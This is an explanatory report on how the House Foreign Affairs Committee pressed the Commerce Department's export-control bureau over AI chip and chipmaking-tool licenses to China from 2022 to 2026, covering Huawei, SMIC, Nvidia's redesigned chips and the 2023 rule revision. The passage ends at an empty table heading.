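# How the House Foreign Affairs Committee responded to U.S. export rules on AI chips, 2022–2025

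## The October 2022 chip rule and the committee's demand for license records

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the U.S. Commerce Department, writes and enforces export controls on goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. In October 2022 it restricted sales to China of chips used to train advanced AI systems and of the machines that make such chips. It tightened those limits in October 2023. In January 2025 it set worldwide license requirements for AI chips under the AI Diffusion Rule, which it stopped enforcing in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee oversees BIS. The committee's leading Republicans, Michael McCaul of Texas through 2024 and Brian Mast of Florida since then, have written to the bureau, questioned its officials and published some of its records. The dispute over those records began before the chip rule and was still going on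 in November 2026.

### Licenses, the Entity List and the committee's powers

An export license is permission from BIS to ship a particular item to a particular recipient. BIS keeps a Commerce Control List of items with possible military uses. Whether a listed item needs a license depends on its destination, recipient and intended use. Everything else under BIS's jurisdiction is classified as EAR99, which consists mostly of ordinary goods and usually ships without a license. When an exporter applies, the Departments of Defense, State and Energy can review the application alongside Commerce. If they cannot agree, the case goes to an interagency Operating Committee. Its chair, a BIS official, decides most cases, and a department that objects has five days to appeal to a higher panel.

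The Entity List names foreign companies that these departments consider a risk to U.S. national security or foreign policy. An exporter needs a license to sell to a listed company, often even for EAR99 goods, but BIS may well grant it, depending largely on the license policy it publishes with each name. Under a "presumption of denial," applicants should expect refusal, and a "policy of denial" is stricter still. Under "case-by-case" review, officials weigh each sale. One company can face two policies at once. BIS listed SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, in December 2020. According to the law firm WSGR, BIS would review applications to supply SMIC case by case, but with a presumption of denial for items "uniquely required" to make advanced chips, those at 10 nanometers or below. For Huawei, the telecommunications company that BIS had listed in May 2019, the presumption applied only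 to items capable of supporting 5G, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024).

License applications are confidential, but Section 1761 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law under which BIS acts, makes an exception for Congress. The section, codified as *§ 4820. Enforcement*, requires BIS to give license information to a committee of appropriate jurisdiction when the chairman or the senior minority member asks for it. McCaul could therefore demand records as the senior minority member in 2022, when Democrats held the House and Gregory Meeks of New York was chairman. Neither the committee nor any member may disclose what a company submitted in confidence unless the full committee finds that withholding it is contrary to the national interest. The next section of the Act requires the President to notify the committee before any change to the export regulations. The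 House also has a Select Committee on China, chaired by Mike Gallagher and then John Moolenaar, which investigates but lacks the Foreign Affairs Committee's authority over export-control bills.

### The rule of October 7, 2022

On October 7, 2022, BIS began to require licenses for exports to China of high-end graphics processors and AI accelerators, chips that carry out many calculations in parallel. The rule also covered other goods bound for Chinese supercomputers, as well as equipment for making advanced semiconductors. It required U.S. citizens, residents and companies to get a license before helping Chinese plants produce advanced chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee later noted that BIS had put no export controls on graphics processors going to China before this rule.

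BIS issued the October 2022 rule to keep American chips and tools from reaching China's army through civilian companies. Under China's strategy of "military-civil fusion", the army can draw on whatever technology those companies develop or buy. According to the committee, the controls came only after U.S. officials discovered that American technology had gone into China's hypersonic weapons program. McCaul's staff later cited this as typical of the bureau, which they said acted after the damage was done.

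In a statement that day, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul Applauds New Export Control Rules for China, Calls for Transparency*, McCaul called the rules "a step in the right direction and a long time coming". He said they would strike at the core of Beijing's strategic aims if BIS enforced them to the strictest standard, but that lax licensing would defeat their purpose. He also reminded BIS that its head, Under Secretary Alan Estevez, had promised under oath to be fully transparent with Congress. McCaul already distrusted the bureau before the rules came out. Days earlier, he had promised a 90-day review of BIS if Republicans won the House in November, according to Export Compliance Daily's *House Foreign Affairs to Initiate Oversight Review of BIS* (2022). The review would consider whether another agency should take over export controls.

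### The letter to Secretary Raimondo

On November 1, twenty-five days after the rule, McCaul wrote to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo in a letter reproduced in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul Oversight Request Examines Effectiveness of New BIS Rules*. "Export control rules are only as strong as their licensing policy," he argued. His evidence was that over six months of 2020 and 2021, BIS had denied less than 1 percent of licenses for Huawei and SMIC, although both were on the Entity List. BIS might also deny few licenses under the new requirement for AI chips.

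He invoked section 1761 and set a deadline of November 15. For every application under the new rule, he wanted the applicant, the item and its control number, the Chinese end user, the estimated value, the license terms, the decision and the level at which officials made it. He also asked what the Departments of Defense, State and Energy had recommended in each case, with the votes. He requested information on the facilities in China that U.S. companies used to develop or refurbish high-end graphics processors, and on BIS's inspections of Chinese buyers, month by month, including companies on the Unverified List, whose use of U.S. goods BIS has been unable to check. He wanted updates every 30 days.

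McCaul asked several questions about "is informed" letters, private notices that BIS uses to impose a license requirement on one company immediately, without issuing a public rule. He asked how BIS chose the recipients, on what legal authority, and whether a recipient had to hand over a list of its Chinese customers. He also asked why some firms appeared to have received letters when others with comparable products had not, and why some seemed to get carve-outs and grace periods. These last two questions were as much about fairness between competitors as about China, and outsiders could do little to answer them because BIS does not publish the letters as it does its rules.

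The rule was less than four weeks old at the time of the letter, so few license decisions could have been made under it. The letter makes more sense as a request for ongoing data, prompted by the Huawei and SMIC figure.

### What a low denial rate shows

That figure came from records BIS had given McCaul in May 2021. The law firm Foley Hoag published the counts, which cover November 9, 2020 to April 20, 2021, in *BIS Releases Statistics on Export Licenses to Huawei and SMIC*.

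| | Huawei | SMIC |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 169 | 206 |
| Approved | 113 | 188 |
| Returned without action | 48 | 17 |
| Denied | 2 | 1 |
| Value approved | $61.4 billion | $41.9 billion |
| Value returned without action | $29.8 billion | $1.2 billion |

McCaul's figure was correct, since three denials in 375 applications is 0.8 percent. But BIS returned another 65 applications without a decision. Foley Hoag thought the likely reasons were missing information or an applicant withdrawing after meeting opposition inside the government, and that kind of withdrawal is close to a refusal. If returned applications are included, nearly three in ten Huawei applications failed to win approval, compared with fewer than one in ten for SMIC.

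Companies also choose which sales to apply for. If BIS announced that it would refuse every sale above some technical line, and exporters believed it, they would apply only for sales below the line, and BIS would approve nearly all of them. The denial rate would be close to zero under this strict policy, as it would be under a lax one, so the rate alone is not evidence of how strict the policy is.

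The kind of goods licensed matters more. *Huawei, SMIC suppliers received billions worth of licenses for U.S. goods* (Freifeld and Alper, Reuters, 2021) reported that 80 of the 113 Huawei licenses and 121 of the 188 SMIC licenses covered non-sensitive goods, which needed a license only because of who was buying. That leaves 100 licenses for more sensitive items in under six months, and people outside the government could not tell from the published totals what those items were.

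Commerce objected in 2021 that an "arbitrary snapshot" of approvals would mislead the public and politicize licensing. It said that exporters use only about half of all licenses, and that the policies for both companies dated from the Trump administration. After McCaul released a second set of data in early 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information to Accompany House Foreign Affairs Committee document* (2023) gave a fuller answer. "The Entity List is not a blacklist," BIS wrote. It said that exporters know the license policy for each company and mostly apply for what they expect to get. The approvals were mainly for EAR99 and other items that it believed raised no significant security concern, and all four departments had taken part in the reviews. BIS added that a listed company may be only an intermediary in a sale, and that dollar values are estimates of what an exporter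 might ship over four years, often well above what it does ship.

The committee's later report gives the last point some support. It put licensed exports of controlled items to all of China at $1.5 billion in 2021. That figure probably does not cover the same goods as the $103 billion in licenses for two companies, since it seems to leave out EAR99 items. Even so, those licenses probably led to far less than $103 billion in trade.

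BIS's assurance that it had followed its license policy did not answer McCaul's existing criticism of the policy itself. In written questions after a July 2022 hearing with Estevez, committee members pointed out that 90 to 95 percent of chipmaking tools are reportedly compatible across chip generations. If so, hardly any tool is "uniquely required" for the most advanced generation, and a presumption of denial limited to such tools would apply to almost nothing. McCaul and Senator Marco Rubio had asked Commerce to change the wording to "capable of producing" and to move the line to 16 nanometers. If they were right about the tools, officials could follow SMIC's license policy to the letter and still approve nearly everything that mattered. The records of individual licenses that McCaul was requesting would have gone a long way toward settling the question.

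He had Democratic support on disclosure. In October 2021, when Meeks was chairman, the committee voted to publish the first set of figures. Meeks also backed the release of the second set.

### The renewed demand and the 90-day review

BIS answered the November letter a week late, with two pages on "is informed" letters and inspections and copies of thirteen such letters. By then Republicans had won the House. On January 13, 2023, in his first weeks as chairman, McCaul (2023) wrote to Raimondo again and attached six unfulfilled requests, the oldest from November 2020. BIS had answered four of them in part and two not at all, and had sent nothing further on the chip rule. He gave Commerce until January 27 and threatened to use "compulsory process", which in practice means subpoenas. He also announced that his 90-day review would go ahead, to determine whether Commerce should keep running the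 export control system. Staff were weighing options from public reporting requirements to moving BIS into the Pentagon, according to C4ISRNET's *GOP pushes tougher China dual use sanctions, cites lax enforcement* (2023).

BIS responded to the pressure on January 31, four days after the deadline, by handing over January to March 2022 data on licenses for Chinese companies on the Entity List. The data partly met the 2020 request but contained nothing on the chip rule, which did not yet exist. McCaul published the totals on February 28 in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *BIS Approved More than $23B of Tech Licenses to Blacklisted Companies* (2023). In those three months, BIS had approved licenses worth more than $23 billion and denied 8 percent of applications. McCaul called the sum "absolutely astounding" and told Estevez that he had the authority to start refusing licenses. When Estevez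 said at a hearing that day that Huawei's license policy was still "under assessment", McCaul followed up with a letter asking whether BIS had stopped issuing Huawei licenses (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *McCaul Demands Clarification on Huawei Licensing Policy*).

The review was meant to take 90 days but took most of the year. McCaul published the report on December 7, 2023, after Huawei released a phone with an advanced Chinese-made chip and BIS revised the chip rule. According to Bloomberg Law's *Republican Slams Lax Enforcement of China Tech Trade Curbs* (2023), the 61-page report accused BIS of approving sensitive exports too readily, putting companies' interests first and being reluctant to act against violators.

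Figures from McCaul's staff suggest that licensing was not the main check on exports of controlled goods to China. In 2020, they wrote, almost 98 percent of exports to China of items on the Commerce Control List went without a license, either because the item needed none for that destination or because an exception applied. They put BIS's approval rate on license applications for such items at nearly 90 percent in 2021.

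The report also examines the loosely used term "presumption of denial", which neither the Act nor the regulations define. Staff described a case in which Commerce and Defense wanted to license a controlled technology for a company that BIS had listed over abuses in Xinjiang, because the export was unrelated to the reason for the listing. State had concerns, but BIS granted the license. McCaul's staff proposed defining the term as refusal in essentially every case, by regulation or, failing that, by statute. They had a similar worry about "is informed" letters, which only impose a license requirement, so BIS could still approve the license.

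The evidence that BIS overrides the other departments is weaker. In fiscal 2019 the Operating Committee took 380 disputed cases, and in 23 of them the outcome went against the majority of departments. BIS processed more than 41,000 applications in fiscal 2021, and fewer than 1 percent reached the Operating Committee. Staff anticipated this point, arguing that the five-day limit on appeals discourages objections. That may be true, but the counts are not enough to establish it. The staff's evidence on inspections is stronger. From 2016 to 2021 U.S. officers made an average of 55 checks a year in China, against about 4,000 active licenses. They worked under an agreement that lets Beijing decline a request, and BIS could seldom find out whether buyers had kept to the conditions of their licenses.

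The report's main recommendation was a policy of denial for exports to China of any item controlled for national security reasons. It also called for majority votes in the Operating Committee and regular reports to Congress on licenses for listed companies. It was less definite on the question McCaul had posed in January. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul Releases 90-Day Review Report of Commerce Department's BIS* (2023) called for "major structural reform" of the bureau but did not list moving it out of Commerce among the recommendations.

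Five days later two assistant secretaries from BIS, Thea Kendler for licensing and Matthew Axelrod for enforcement, testified on the bureau's work before the oversight subcommittee, which Brian Mast then chaired. In July 2024, after a request from the committee, BIS published its own account of license applications for listed Chinese companies from 2018 through 2023. According to Export Compliance Daily (2024), BIS argued that a rise in applications "demonstrates that BIS has applied additional scrutiny", since most were for commercial items less sensitive than those it controls for all of China. The rise does show that more sales needed permission, but not how closely officials reviewed each application.

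One recommendation became law in 2025, when President Trump signed a bill that requires Commerce to report every year to the committee and the Senate Banking Committee on licenses and inspections for companies on the Entity List and a related list of military end users. Mondaq's *Department of Commerce required to annually report export licensing information* pointed out that Congress could already have requested all of this information. BIS must now send it without being asked. Most of it stays confidential under the House-passed text on congress.wiki.

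### The release of November 2026

The public got its first detailed look at AI chip licenses on November 19, 2026, four years after McCaul's letter, when Mast, by then chairman, published records of applications to sell Nvidia and AMD chips to China. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026). The approvals, from December 2025 through May 2026, included Nvidia's H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X. Tencent's share was 150,000 chips, Alibaba's 75,000, Baidu's 43,000 and the carmaker BYD's 4,000, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne, *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026).

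All four companies are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, and together they account for about 31 percent of the approved chips. Chris McGuire, a former U.S. official, called that share "astonishing" and doubted that Commerce had made any serious security review. His point applies less clearly to some buyers, which joined the list only after BIS had cleared their licenses, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). McGuire also spoke of chips "shipped", but the entries are labeled "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce official, had told the committee in July that there had been "very few" shipments. Reuters has since reported that several large Chinese internet companies received about 10,000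 H200s each, and Nvidia says it has stopped shipping the chip to China.

BIS approved about a quarter of the chips that companies asked for. This share is not directly comparable to the much higher approval rates for Huawei and SMIC, because it counts chips rather than applications and the remaining three quarters may include requests that BIS had returned or not yet decided. Commerce defended the approvals much as it had defended the earlier ones, by citing the published policy. Trump had agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China, and a January 2026 rule replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for applicants that meet added security requirements.

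Mast called the release "the most detailed public disclosure in the history of the Export Control Reform Act". He presented it as an exercise of his authority as chairman and did not mention a committee vote in his announcement. In 2021 the committee had voted before publishing far less information. That release gave totals for two companies and did not name the American firms selling to them.

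## The letters after Huawei's Mate 60 Pro

On August 29, 2023, while McCaul's staff were still reviewing BIS, Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro, a 5G phone. Raimondo was visiting China that week. TechInsights, a Canadian research firm, took the phone apart and concluded that SMIC had made its processor, the Kirin 9000s, on a 7-nanometer process. Both Huawei and SMIC were on the Entity List, and BIS had written SMIC's license policy to keep the company from producing chips at 10 nanometers or below.

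Losing access to 5G chips had badly hurt Huawei. It sold 240 million phones in 2019, but early in 2023 it hoped to sell only 30 million that year, according to Gregory Allen's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, an October 2023 paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. With the new chip, Huawei reportedly expected to sell 60 million in 2024.

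### How SMIC made the chip

"7-nanometer" names a generation of chip manufacturing technology. The number no longer matches the size of any part of the chip, but a lower number means smaller, more tightly packed transistors, which make a chip faster or let it use less power. TechInsights measured the spacing of the Kirin's transistors and wiring and found that the chip was more advanced than those from SMIC's 14-nanometer process, but had larger features than 5-nanometer chips.

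Chipmakers print these patterns on silicon with light. The machines that print the finest patterns use extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and the Dutch government, at U.S. urging, had not let it ship any to China. SMIC has older deep ultraviolet machines, which chipmakers usually use for the 28- to 14-nanometer generations. These machines can reach 7 nanometers through multi-patterning, in which engineers split a dense pattern into several coarser ones and print them in turn on the same layer. CSIS's *Contextualizing the National Security Concerns over China's Domestically Produced High-End Chip* put the number of passes at three or four. Each pass takes machine time and adds a chance of error, so the chips cost more and fewer of them work. TSMC, the leading Taiwanese chipmaker, mass-produced 7-nanometer chips this way in 2018.

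By July 2022, three months before BIS issued its chip rule, SMIC was already selling simpler 7-nanometer chips for cryptocurrency mining. The Mate 60 Pro's processor was harder to make, and Huawei needed it in much larger numbers. When the phone came out, TSMC and Samsung were already producing 3-nanometer chips.

### The letter of September 14

Ten House Republicans wrote to Under Secretary Estevez on September 14 (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2023). Four of them chaired full or select committees: McCaul, Cathy McMorris Rodgers of Energy and Commerce, Mike Rogers of Armed Services, and Gallagher of the Select Committee on China. Mast, then a subcommittee chairman, also signed. They said they were "extremely troubled and perplexed" by BIS's inability to write and enforce its rules. They argued that because U.S. technology is used throughout the chip supply chain, the reports about the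 phone "suggest a violation" of export controls. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's press release, *McCaul Leads House Chairs Urging Action Against Huawei and SMIC* (2023), went further and called it "a blatant violation".

The signers also wrote that BIS had granted licenses worth "hundreds of billions of dollars" to companies under Communist Party control. The totals the committee had published came to about $126 billion and covered two periods lasting less than nine months combined. The full sum may well have been in the hundreds of billions, though exporters ship much less than their licenses allow.

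They asked for a briefing by September 28 from BIS and the export control offices at Defense, State and Energy, and made seven demands.

| Demand | Rules in September 2023 | What would change |
|---|---|---|
| Full blocking sanctions on SMIC and Huawei | Export licensing | Treasury would freeze their U.S. assets and bar Americans from nearly all business with them |
| Import bar on SMIC chips | No general bar | The President would keep some or all SMIC chips out of the country |
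| Entity List and foreign direct product rule for both companies and all subsidiaries | Both already on the list; direct product rule for Huawei only | Suppliers abroad would need licenses to sell SMIC goods made with U.S. technology |
| Policy of denial on all items for Huawei and spin-offs such as Honor | Presumption of denial, but case-by-case review below 5G | BIS would also refuse sales for 4G and older equipment |
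| Policy of denial on all items for SMIC, with no license exceptions | Presumption of denial only for items "uniquely required" at 10 nanometers or below | BIS would also refuse tools for older chips |
| Revocation of all existing licenses | Licenses typically valid for four years | Exporters would have to stop deliveries that BIS had approved |
| Criminal charges against executives | Huawei under indictment for earlier conduct | Individuals would face prosecution for willful violations |

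Estevez could not have carried out several of these measures himself. The Treasury Department runs blocking sanctions, and the Justice Department brings criminal charges. The import law the signers cited authorizes the President to bar imports only from those who have violated national security export controls. The import bar and the prosecutions therefore depended on SMIC having broken the law, but BIS and its partner departments could refuse or revoke licenses without proving a violation.

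Some of what the signers wanted was already in force. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2020) had left SMIC with no license exceptions. But extending the direct product rule to SMIC would have tightened the controls. U.S. toolmakers build much of their equipment in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia, and according to Allen, they sometimes needed no license to ship it to SMIC because it did not count as U.S.-origin.

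### Raimondo's two statements

At a House Science Committee hearing on September 19, Raimondo told lawmakers that "we don't have any evidence" that Huawei could make 7-nanometer chips at scale (Shepardson, 2023, *US has no evidence Huawei can make advanced smartphones in large volumes*). On October 4, she told a Senate committee that the reports about the chip were "incredibly disturbing" and that "we need different tools" (Lim, 2023, *Why U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo is calling Huawei's new phone*). McCaul and Gallagher, who quoted her as saying "deeply disturbing", took this to mean she had changed her mind, but she could have found the chip disturbing and still doubted that Huawei could make many of them.

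The industry estimates that Allen collected seem to weaken her doubt about scale. One source told him that SMIC's advanced plants could process 35,000 silicon wafers a month and used about a third of that capacity for 7-nanometer chips. Allen assumed 550 phone chips per wafer. If half of the chips work, as his sources believed, SMIC could make about 38 million usable chips a year. If only 15 percent work, the low estimate in the other CSIS analysis, it could make about 12 million. Huawei expected to sell roughly 20 million phones with the new chip in 2023 and 60 million phones in 2024. The higher chip estimate is nearly twice the 2023 sales figure but well short of the 2024 one.

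Estevez later told the committee that no commercial company could sustain such a "low yield process". Commercial viability is a poor test for a company with state backing. Allen estimated that a subsidy of $4.2 billion a year would pay for all of SMIC's 7-nanometer output, even at 35,000 wafers a month.

### The letter of October 6

McCaul and Gallagher then bypassed the Commerce Department and wrote to National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan, in a letter reproduced in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul, Gallagher Urge White House to Rectify Commerce's Export Control Failures* (2023). They argued that the export controls were sound despite the phone, but that the bureaucracy running them was failing. They wrote that BIS "does not understand technology at all", listened to industry more than to Congress, and was not following White House policy.

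Their main evidence was the bureau's treatment of SMIC. In 2007 BIS made SMIC a "validated end-user", a status that lets a company receive certain controlled goods without individual licenses. In 2015 it lifted controls on some chipmaking tools, including lithography machines. In 2020 it put SMIC on the Entity List under a license policy they called "loophole-riddled".

All three decisions came before the Biden administration, so this history better supports the claim that BIS had long been lenient than the claim that it was defying Sullivan. BIS also did not set SMIC's license policy alone. The End-User Review Committee, which includes Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes Treasury, adds companies to the Entity List by majority vote but changes their entries only by unanimous vote, so any one of those departments could have blocked a stricter policy for SMIC.

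McCaul and Gallagher made four demands:

- BIS should update the October 2022 rule and issue it in final form, without the workarounds for advanced chips and tools.
- The administration should impose full blocking sanctions on SMIC and Huawei.
- BIS should require licenses for cloud computing. A Chinese company could rent time on restricted chips in a data center abroad, and no chip would ever cross the border.
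- BIS should enforce its policy of moving companies from the Unverified List to the Entity List when it cannot complete a check within 60 days.

On the last point, they complained that in August BIS had taken 27 companies off the Unverified List after an average of 728 days. The 60-day policy began in October 2022, more than halfway through that period, but it had been in place for ten months when BIS removed the companies. They described the transfer as automatic, while Export Compliance Daily's *Lawmakers Call for Swift Update to China Chip Controls* described a policy that allows BIS to make it.

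They also asked to know within two weeks whether any agency had formally recommended against the October 2022 rule before it came out, what intelligence had changed Raimondo's view of SMIC, and whether any member of the End-User Review Committee had formally raised concerns about SMIC's license policy. The last answer would have helped show whether BIS or the whole group of departments was responsible for that policy.

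The two chairmen also wrote that BIS's weakness had left SMIC "more advanced than any current U.S.-based foundry". A foundry makes chips to other companies' designs, and the claim is true only if Intel is excluded because it made chips mostly for itself. GlobalFoundries, the largest American foundry, gave up on 7-nanometer chips in 2018, but nextpit's *Huawei Mate 60 Pro Teardown Confirms Chinese 7nm Breakthrough* counted Intel among the few companies with technology of this class. Manners (2024), in *Huawei Mate 60 Pro processor made on SMIC 7nm N+2 process*, reported that Raimondo made the opposite comparison in April 2024, when she told CBS News that Huawei's chip was "years behind what we have in the United States". But the best chips in American products, such as the 3-nanometer processor in Apple's latest iPhones, came from TSMC.

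### Whether SMIC broke the law

SMIC certainly used American technology. Industry experts told Allen that Chinese toolmakers could not supply even 10 percent of the kinds of equipment a 7-nanometer plant needs, and no such plant runs without controlled U.S. technology. But SMIC could have acquired most of the equipment legally, so this does not show whether SMIC or its suppliers broke the law.

SMIC was selling 14-nanometer chips in 2019, a year before BIS listed it, so by Allen's account it already had nearly all the tools it needed for 7-nanometer chips. After the listing, SMIC kept buying tools under license. Hardly any tool met the "uniquely required" test, and BIS frequently approved the sales. Allen's sources said that after August 2021 BIS typically refused applications for SMIC's most advanced plants. SMIC could also buy from Japan and the Netherlands, whose controls did not take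 effect until July and September 2023, respectively.

The October 2022 rule closed part of this gap by barring U.S. suppliers from selling to a plant they knew was making advanced chips, but SMIC has other plants. The consulting firm SemiAnalysis argued that SMIC was buying tools for 28-nanometer production and using them for 7-nanometer chips, which would be illegal. One of Allen's sources called illegal diversion of parts and materials "rampant", while others said the rumors about whole machines were false, and nobody had offered proof either way.

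The rules on selling to Huawei are stricter, and they make the case against SMIC much stronger. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020) requires a foreign company to have a license to sell Huawei a chip if major equipment in the company's plant is the product of certain U.S. technology and the company knows that Huawei is a party to the sale. The rule covers sales within China and applies regardless of when the plant bought its equipment. SMIC obviously knew who its customer was. The sale was illegal unless SMIC had a license, which BIS would have been expected to refuse for a 5G chip, or its major equipment fell outside the rule. Allen concluded that a violation "does indeed seem to be the case".

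The signers were therefore probably right that SMIC had broken the law. But a violation by SMIC is an enforcement problem in China, where BIS has little power to enforce its rules, and does not show that BIS had granted licenses too freely. The equipment that SMIC bought legally is better evidence for that complaint.

Evidence of an illegal equipment sale came later. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026) that Applied Materials, an American toolmaker, had shipped about $126 million of ion implanters through South Korea to a Chinese company on the Entity List in 2021 and 2022 without a license. Ion implanters add charged atoms to silicon to change how it conducts electricity. BIS did not name the customer, but Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026) identified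 it as SMIC. Neither account connects the machines to the Kirin chip.

At a committee hearing on March 21, 2024, McCaul asked Estevez whether SMIC had violated U.S. export controls. "Potentially, yes," Estevez answered, according to Export Compliance Daily's *China's SMIC 'Potentially' Violated US Export Controls, BIS Leader Says* (2024). McCaul replied, "I'm not a scientist, but I would say they did." Estevez would not say whether BIS was investigating. He stressed that SMIC had obtained tools before BIS updated its controls in October 2023 and said those tools would "ossify over time". That timing helps explain how SMIC could make the chip, but under the Huawei rule it is not a defense for selling the chip.

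### Objections and replies

No Democrat signed either letter. At a hearing in February 2023, Meeks, by then the committee's senior Democrat, had already disputed McCaul's view that the Entity List was porous. He wanted more diplomacy and called alliances "our superpower", according to the Coalition for Prosperous America's *House Foreign Affairs Committee Spars Over China Export Controls*. The think tank ITIF objected on commercial grounds in *Stronger Semiconductor Export Controls on China Will Likely Harm Allied Semiconductor Competitiveness* (2023).

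Allen's findings give both objections some support. His sources told him that Japanese and South Korean suppliers were taking over business that U.S. firms had lost in China. He doubted a presumption of denial for all items would close SMIC's advanced plants. BIS had put the memory-chip maker YMTC under that policy in December 2022, and by the following autumn YMTC was reportedly confident enough to restart advanced production with stockpiled, foreign and Chinese equipment. Allen thought only sudden, joint restrictions on all of China by the United States, Japan and the Netherlands offered a clear way to shut SMIC's plants. He expected allies to resist such a step if SMIC had bought nearly all its equipment legally. He favored broader controls, so his objection was to restricting only two companies.

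The administration also had a different aim. In early September, Sullivan described its approach as a "small yard, high fence", with restrictions focused narrowly on national security. Blocking all exports to Huawei and SMIC, including ordinary commercial goods, does not fit that approach. A BIS spokesperson told Radio Free Asia (2023) that restrictions since 2019 had "knocked Huawei down and forced it to reinvent itself" at substantial cost, and that export controls were only one of the government's tools.

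BIS's funding was also in dispute. McCaul and Gallagher had told Sullivan that Congress had given BIS "significant resources". Estevez testified in March 2024 that the bureau had 150 enforcement agents, and its budget for core export control work, adjusted for inflation, had not grown since 2010. He said his staff were pulling records by hand to answer congressional requests because their computer systems dated from the mid-2000s.

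BIS said in September 2023 it would answer the first letter "via appropriate channels". BIS and the White House did not respond when Export Compliance Daily asked for comment on the second letter, and neither appears to have published a reply to either letter. When McCaul wrote to Estevez about SMIC again in November 2024, Commerce again said it would respond "through the appropriate channels", according to Export Compliance Daily's *McCaul Seeks Probe of SMIC's Compliance With US Export Controls*.

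## The October 2023 rule and what became of the committee's demands

On October 17, 2023, BIS revised its year-old chip rule, eleven days after McCaul and Gallagher demanded an update in their letter to Sullivan. The problem with the original rule had emerged within weeks of its release, when Nvidia already had a chip for the Chinese market that matched the restricted A100 in computing power and needed no license.

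### How Nvidia designed around the limits

The October 2022 rule required a license for a chip only if it reached both of two limits. The first was a computing power score of 4,800. BIS calculated a chip's score by multiplying the trillions of operations it performs each second by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The second was an interconnect speed, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, of 600 gigabytes per second. Interconnect speed matters because developers train large AI models on thousands of chips that must keep sharing their results.

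Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 312 × 16, or 4,992. Its interconnect runs at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. For the Chinese market, Nvidia made the A800, which has the same computing power but an interconnect that runs at 400 gigabytes per second. The A800 reached only one of the two limits, so Nvidia could sell it freely.

In October 2023 BIS dropped the interconnect test. Any data center chip that scored 4,800 or more, including the A800, now needed a license for China. BIS also began to measure performance density (the score divided by the chip's area in square millimeters) to stop buyers from assembling the same computing power from many small chips. A chip scoring as little as 1,600 needed a license if its density was 5.92 or more. For some weaker chips, exporters had to notify BIS before shipping and give it a chance to object.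 This requirement started at a score of 2,400 for chips with a density of at least 1.6, and at 1,600 for those with a density of at least 3.2.

| | A100 | A800 | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing score | 4,992 | 4,992 | 2,368 |
| Interconnect (gigabytes per second) | 600 | 400 | 900 |
| Performance density | 6.0 | 6.0 | 2.9 |
| License needed under the 2022 limits | Yes | No | No |
| License needed under the 2023 limits | Yes | Yes | No |

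Nvidia responded with the H20, which scores 32 points below the start of the notification band. Because the interconnect test was gone, Nvidia could give the H20 a faster connection than the A100 had. BIS had set no limit on memory speed either, and the H20 reads its memory about twice as fast as the A100, which helps it run trained models. The H20 has less than half the A100's computing power, so the new rule did restrict Chinese buyers somewhat. But Nvidia sold the H20 to China without a license until April 2025.

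### McCaul's two statements

In July 2023, the heads of several American chip companies were coming to Washington to argue for weaker controls. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul Statement Ahead of Chip CEOs Efforts to Stop U.S. Export Controls*, McCaul supported the 2022 rule but said it was "vital" to update it, and that the White House "must put national security ahead of commercial interests."

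The Semiconductor Industry Association, the chipmakers' lobby, asked the administration to hold off. The trade publication WTTL quoted the association's warning that repeated restrictions, which it called overly broad, ambiguous and at times unilateral, could make American companies less competitive, disrupt supply chains and provoke China to retaliate. The A800 supports part of this complaint, since Nvidia had designed it to comply with the rule and lost the right to sell it freely about a year later. But it's hard to see how BIS could have kept a limit that a company could avoid by slowing one part of a chip.

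The Select Committee on China made the most precise request for a change. Gallagher and its senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, wrote to Raimondo on July 28 that companies had found workarounds that gave China legal access to chips able to train AI models efficiently. In the letter, reproduced in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Administration must strengthen export controls to maintain “technological edge” over Chinese military* (2023), they asked BIS to lower the 600-gigabyte limit and consider measures on cloud computing. A limit below 400 would have covered the A800, but Nvidia could have slowed the interconnect again. BIS went further than the two men had asked by dropping interconnect speed as a criterion.

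When the new rule came out, McCaul said it would "move the ball forward" in cutting off Xi Jinping's access to AI chips (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *McCaul Statement on Commerce's Updated Rules on AI Chip Exports*, 2023). "Continued vigilance is now required to prevent circumvention and limit workarounds," he added. Eleven days earlier, McCaul and Gallagher (2023) had called BIS a "stagnant, obscured bureaucracy" without "the will to act". McCaul's three-sentence statement on the rule did not criticize the bureau or mention SMIC or Huawei. He had responded similarly to the 2022 rule, welcoming it but warning about how BIS would apply it.

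The change in tone also reflects a different subject. The letter was mostly about chips made in China. The new limits restricted China's purchases of the A800 and similar products, and did nothing to stop SMIC from producing processors for Huawei.

The letter to Sullivan probably had little influence on the rule. BIS could hardly have drafted new technical limits and cleared them with other departments in the eleven days between the letter and the rule. Executives were also lobbying against tighter controls in July, so they must have thought an update was likely by then. The committee's July requests came early enough to have had some influence, but the administration also had its own reason to act, since Nvidia was selling China the computing power that the 2022 rule was supposed to deny it.

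### What BIS did about the four demands

| Demand of October 6, 2023 | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
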